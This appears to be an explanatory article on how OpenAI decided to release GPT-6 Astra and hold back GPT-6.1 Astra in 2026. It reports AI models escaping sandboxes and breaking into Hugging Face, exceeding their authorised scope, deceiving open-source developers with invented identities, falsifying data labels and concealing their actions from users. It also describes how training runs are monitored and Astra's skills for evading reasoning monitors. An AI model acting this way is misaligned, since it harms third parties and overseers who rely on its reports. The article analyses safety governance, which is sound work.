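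People also disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of such models at all. AISI warns that publication creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can recall the copies. It also recognizes benefits, including privacy, lower costs, and safety research that requires access to the weights. It recommends combining several partial protections and doesn't claim that any current approach guarantees safety.

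Supporters of open models can cite Hugging Face, which had to use one in July after closed models refused to help. Fewer mistaken refusals would solve part of that problem, but a company under attack may also have good reasons to keep its logs and passwords on its own machines, which requires a downloadable model.

The safeguards on closed models may also slow the progress of open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses a US official's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most advanced hacking out of the training data, which might explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker at exploits than at general work. This is speculation based on an unproven accusation, and developers could still give models those skills by other means.

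If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability would appear in March or April 2027. It could take longer if open models don't repeat the most recent jumps. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre is already urging organizations to reassess their defenses, and the agency advises them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

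## How is the decision to release made?

No test can rule out a serious failure during a week of unsupervised work, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept. At OpenAI, leadership decides on the advice of an internal safety group. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model with Critical hacking ability. Outside testers had examined the model before release and found some serious problems, but they had little time and no vote on whether to release it. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't stay within its permissions well enough.

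### The steps at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that might help the thief break into the billing company's payment server. OpenAI first tests how capable the model is, because its obligations under its *Preparedness Framework* depend on the result. It may not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

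Staff then describe the safeguards, and the evidence that they work, in a Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews this report and another on the model's capabilities. It assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with every safeguard running. For the payment server, the group would ask how likely the thief is to get a working exploit anyway, and how much damage he could do with it. The group advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

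Outsiders see only a summary of the Safeguards Report, in the system card. OpenAI reasonably leaves out details that could help attackers, but the summary for Astra also leaves out any estimate of the residual risk and whether anyone in the group disagreed. "Sufficiently minimized" leaves a lot to judgment, so these omissions make it hard to tell how strict the decision was.

The people who make this judgment also run a business. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its preparedness team's work among other teams before a planned stock market listing. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders for each risk area report to the head of safety.

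OpenAI's directors have a legal reason to resist commercial pressure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure on condition that its directors consider only its mission when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the two officials obtained.

### What the attack on Hugging Face changed

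In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on very hard problems from ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing tasks. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, so this was unauthorized action, not misuse. Forlini reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, and that the company learned of the attack a week later.

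Axios reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, as testers often do to find out what a model can do without them. OpenAI later concluded from its own testing that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. If so, the models were more dangerous in the laboratory than in customers' hands, and reviewing them only just before release would be too late.

OpenAI immediately paused its research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Each run could resume once it met new requirements. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed in the meantime.

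OpenAI now requires code written by a model to run in a stronger sandbox. It has redesigned its networks so that breaking into one research run, or a service that supports it, should not be enough to reach the internet or the company's other networks. It also now requires evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. Classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to stronger models, which examine the whole sequence of actions. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes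 that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack to see whether its new system would have caught it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. The replay is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI built the system with this incident in mind.

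On September 20, a model in training exploited a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was much faster than a week. But the network isolation had failed again, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run under the new rules.

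OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the company's November account. OpenAI has also built a central control that can cut off a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researchers running the experiment haven't built in their own off switch.

### Astra, from warning to release

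| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI decides that Astra may have Critical hacking ability |
| August 18 | It discloses the training pause and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| August 28 | It restarts that run |
| September 1 | It designates Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | It releases Astra |
| September 22 | It releases the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which it treats as High |
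| September 28 | It announces that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

When OpenAI issued its August warning, it hadn't finished testing Astra and couldn't rule out the Critical level. It applied the stricter rules anyway, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists as isolated test environments, restricted tools and network access, encrypted model weights and more monitoring. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't comply. This was a cautious standard, because the possibility of reaching the Critical level was enough to trigger it. Astra came out only a few weeks late, a small drawback compared with the risk of working under looser rules.

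OpenAI's own staff also had to wait to use Astra models as coding agents until the models had passed alignment tests and then gone through a period of restricted access. OpenAI later used its experience from this stage to design the system that monitors Astra's outside users.

OpenAI released Astra because it judged that all the layers of safeguards together left an acceptable risk. It declared the safeguards sufficient on September 1, in the same announcement that designated Astra as Critical. There were still known problems at that point. OpenAI's own red-teamers had found new jailbreaks, and it was still testing the fixes. Astra's written reasoning was also less useful to monitors than Sol's.

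Much of the published evidence compares Astra with Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refuses more jailbreaks, resists more injections and oversteps less often. But being safer than Sol is a weak standard, because Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison also leaves out how much harm each failure could do. If a new model fails half as often as the old one but each failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by 50%.

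OpenAI reduced this risk by releasing Astra in stages and at first giving only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking capabilities. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos, which it offered only to approved organizations.

A staged release also requires developers to keep revisiting the decision. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The risks grow with the length of a task, so evidence about the September 3 release doesn't necessarily apply to agents that run continuously.

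### What outside testers could examine

OpenAI promised in August that government agencies and independent organizations would test Astra's hacking ability before release. It also had outsiders test the model's alignment and safeguards, but their access varied. The private firms looking for jailbreaks could see which safeguard had blocked each request. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received a version of Astra designed to answer requests the normal version would refuse. Apollo Research had only three days with a nearly finished version and could read its reasoning on two of those days.

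Apollo's results looked good for Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo warned against reading much into the low rates, partly because it had little time and Astra often suspected it was being tested.

AISI found the most worrying behavior in its simulated hacking challenges where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. It designed these challenges to test for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software the target depends on, because AI models had recently attacked real open-source projects this way. Other models simulated the results of every tool call, so Astra couldn't harm anyone.

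Some of Astra's attacks on outside targets were elaborate. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project unrelated to its task, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. In a set of runs chosen because they were likely to produce such behavior, its reasoning always considered what was in scope, but it often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, and sometimes continued after receiving only an automated reply.

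A clear rule against using the internet nearly eliminated the attacks, so companies can lower the risk by stating limits explicitly. But the engineer who asks for an overnight repair can't list everything the agent shouldn't do.

OpenAI had run its own test for similar behavior. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and put an easier target in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, where the agent ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

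These results made Astra look much better behaved than Sol. But in the study AISI published on September 28, Astra broke safety rules more often than Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which relays the news agency AFP.

Both findings could be right. OpenAI's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, and Astra may have learned to recognize the kinds of boundary it met there without learning to infer others. OpenAI didn't build training tasks to match its planted prize, so the improvement did carry over to some new situations. Alternatively, Astra may have attacked the open-source projects because it could tell they were fake. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI released the model.

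In the system card published on release day, OpenAI claimed that Astra was better aligned than Sol but gave AISI's figures only for Astra. The comparison of AISI's figures for the two models, which was less favorable to Astra than OpenAI's claim, came out 25 days later. OpenAI did amend the card a week after the release to warn that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit outside them.

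AISI also examined whether Astra had abilities that would help it avoid monitoring. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve math problems with an estimated time horizon of 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. When told how to write its reasoning, for example to avoid certain words, Astra complied 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Its written reasoning is therefore a less complete and less reliable basis for monitoring. AISI did not have time to test whether Astra evades monitors in agent tasks, so these results show only that it has some of the skills needed to do so.

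Outside testers also had trouble monitoring Astra. Users normally get summaries of its reasoning instead of the full text. AISI had planned to rely on such summaries in its cyber evaluations, but up to 80% of them were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. OpenAI has promised not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't said what that limit is.

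### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization. It also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. ITPro cites reports that the model was more deceptive than earlier versions and didn't tell people about some of its actions.

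For the billing company, the second fault could be as serious as the first. The engineer sleeps while the agent works, so she relies on its report in the morning. If the agent claims to have run tests it skipped, or doesn't mention that it used a colleague's password, she may approve a repair she would otherwise have rejected.

Jain described a tradeoff between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up at obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An agent that doesn't give up is more likely to finish the repair by morning, but the same persistence had led OpenAI's long-running model to get around its restrictions and post to GitHub.

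Jain's reasons for the decision concerned neither hacking ability nor jailbreaks, which shows that OpenAI's release standard covers more than catastrophic misuse and that the company will sometimes give up a release over a problem less dramatic than a break-in. It is unclear how strict the standard is, because OpenAI announced the decision without giving test results. Astra also failed to stay within scope in AISI's test, so it would be useful to know whether it would have met the standard that its successor failed.

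A model can cause harm before it is released. ITPro notes that the recent incidents had mostly happened during internal evaluations, and that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. These checks are better suited than a release decision to preventing another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

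### Who should judge the evidence?

Some people want to leave these decisions to developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, argues that the companies should manage any safety risks themselves and that the warnings are "becoming a panic". Others worry that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Developers know their models best and can act quickly. OpenAI, for example, has a response team on duty around the clock and can tighten its safeguards or withdraw access if a staged release goes badly.

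Rapid repair works well for mistakes that are found early and can be undone, but it does little once an attacker has obtained an exploit or a hijacked agent has sent out customer records. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a developer can reject its own product. But one such decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

Another proposal is to require a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. OpenAI has introduced safety cases as part of its new process. For Astra, the argument would need to show at least that attackers can't unlock its hacking abilities, that it won't attack anyone on its own, and that a monitor would stop it in time if it did.

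Setting the claims out this way makes the weak ones easier to find. The claim about attackers is fairly well supported, since four experienced firms failed to find a serious jailbreak. The claim about Astra's own behavior is much weaker, because OpenAI's tests and AISI's disagree. The safety case therefore depends more on the monitor, which runs alongside the agent and can intervene too late. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that Astra was safe enough for tasks in a closed sandbox but not for ones with open internet access. However, if only the developer's staff can read the safety case, the developer is still judging its own work.

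Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down and submit its models to external evaluation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Evaluators could work inside a company throughout training, which would give them more than three days for their work and let them see the stage at which models attacked Hugging Face. The main difficulties are independence and secrecy. An evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to embarrass it, and each additional person with access to an unreleased model adds a security risk.

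The Astra case supports giving outside evaluators enough time and the right to publish their results before release. Whether they should be able to block a release is harder to decide. The US government effectively blocked Fable 5 for 18 days over a jailbreak when there was no agreed way to measure how severe it was, and an auditor with a veto would face the same problem.

Existing law mostly requires developers to document and reassess what they do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It applies to models above legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds, and the company still uses it for decisions that go beyond the law.

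Under the EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Six months is a long time at the current pace. Astra was released 27 days after a first warning and was running always-on agents 26 days later. OpenAI must also revise a report whenever further training changes what a model can do or a new integration makes it riskier, and this duty may therefore matter more than the six-month review.
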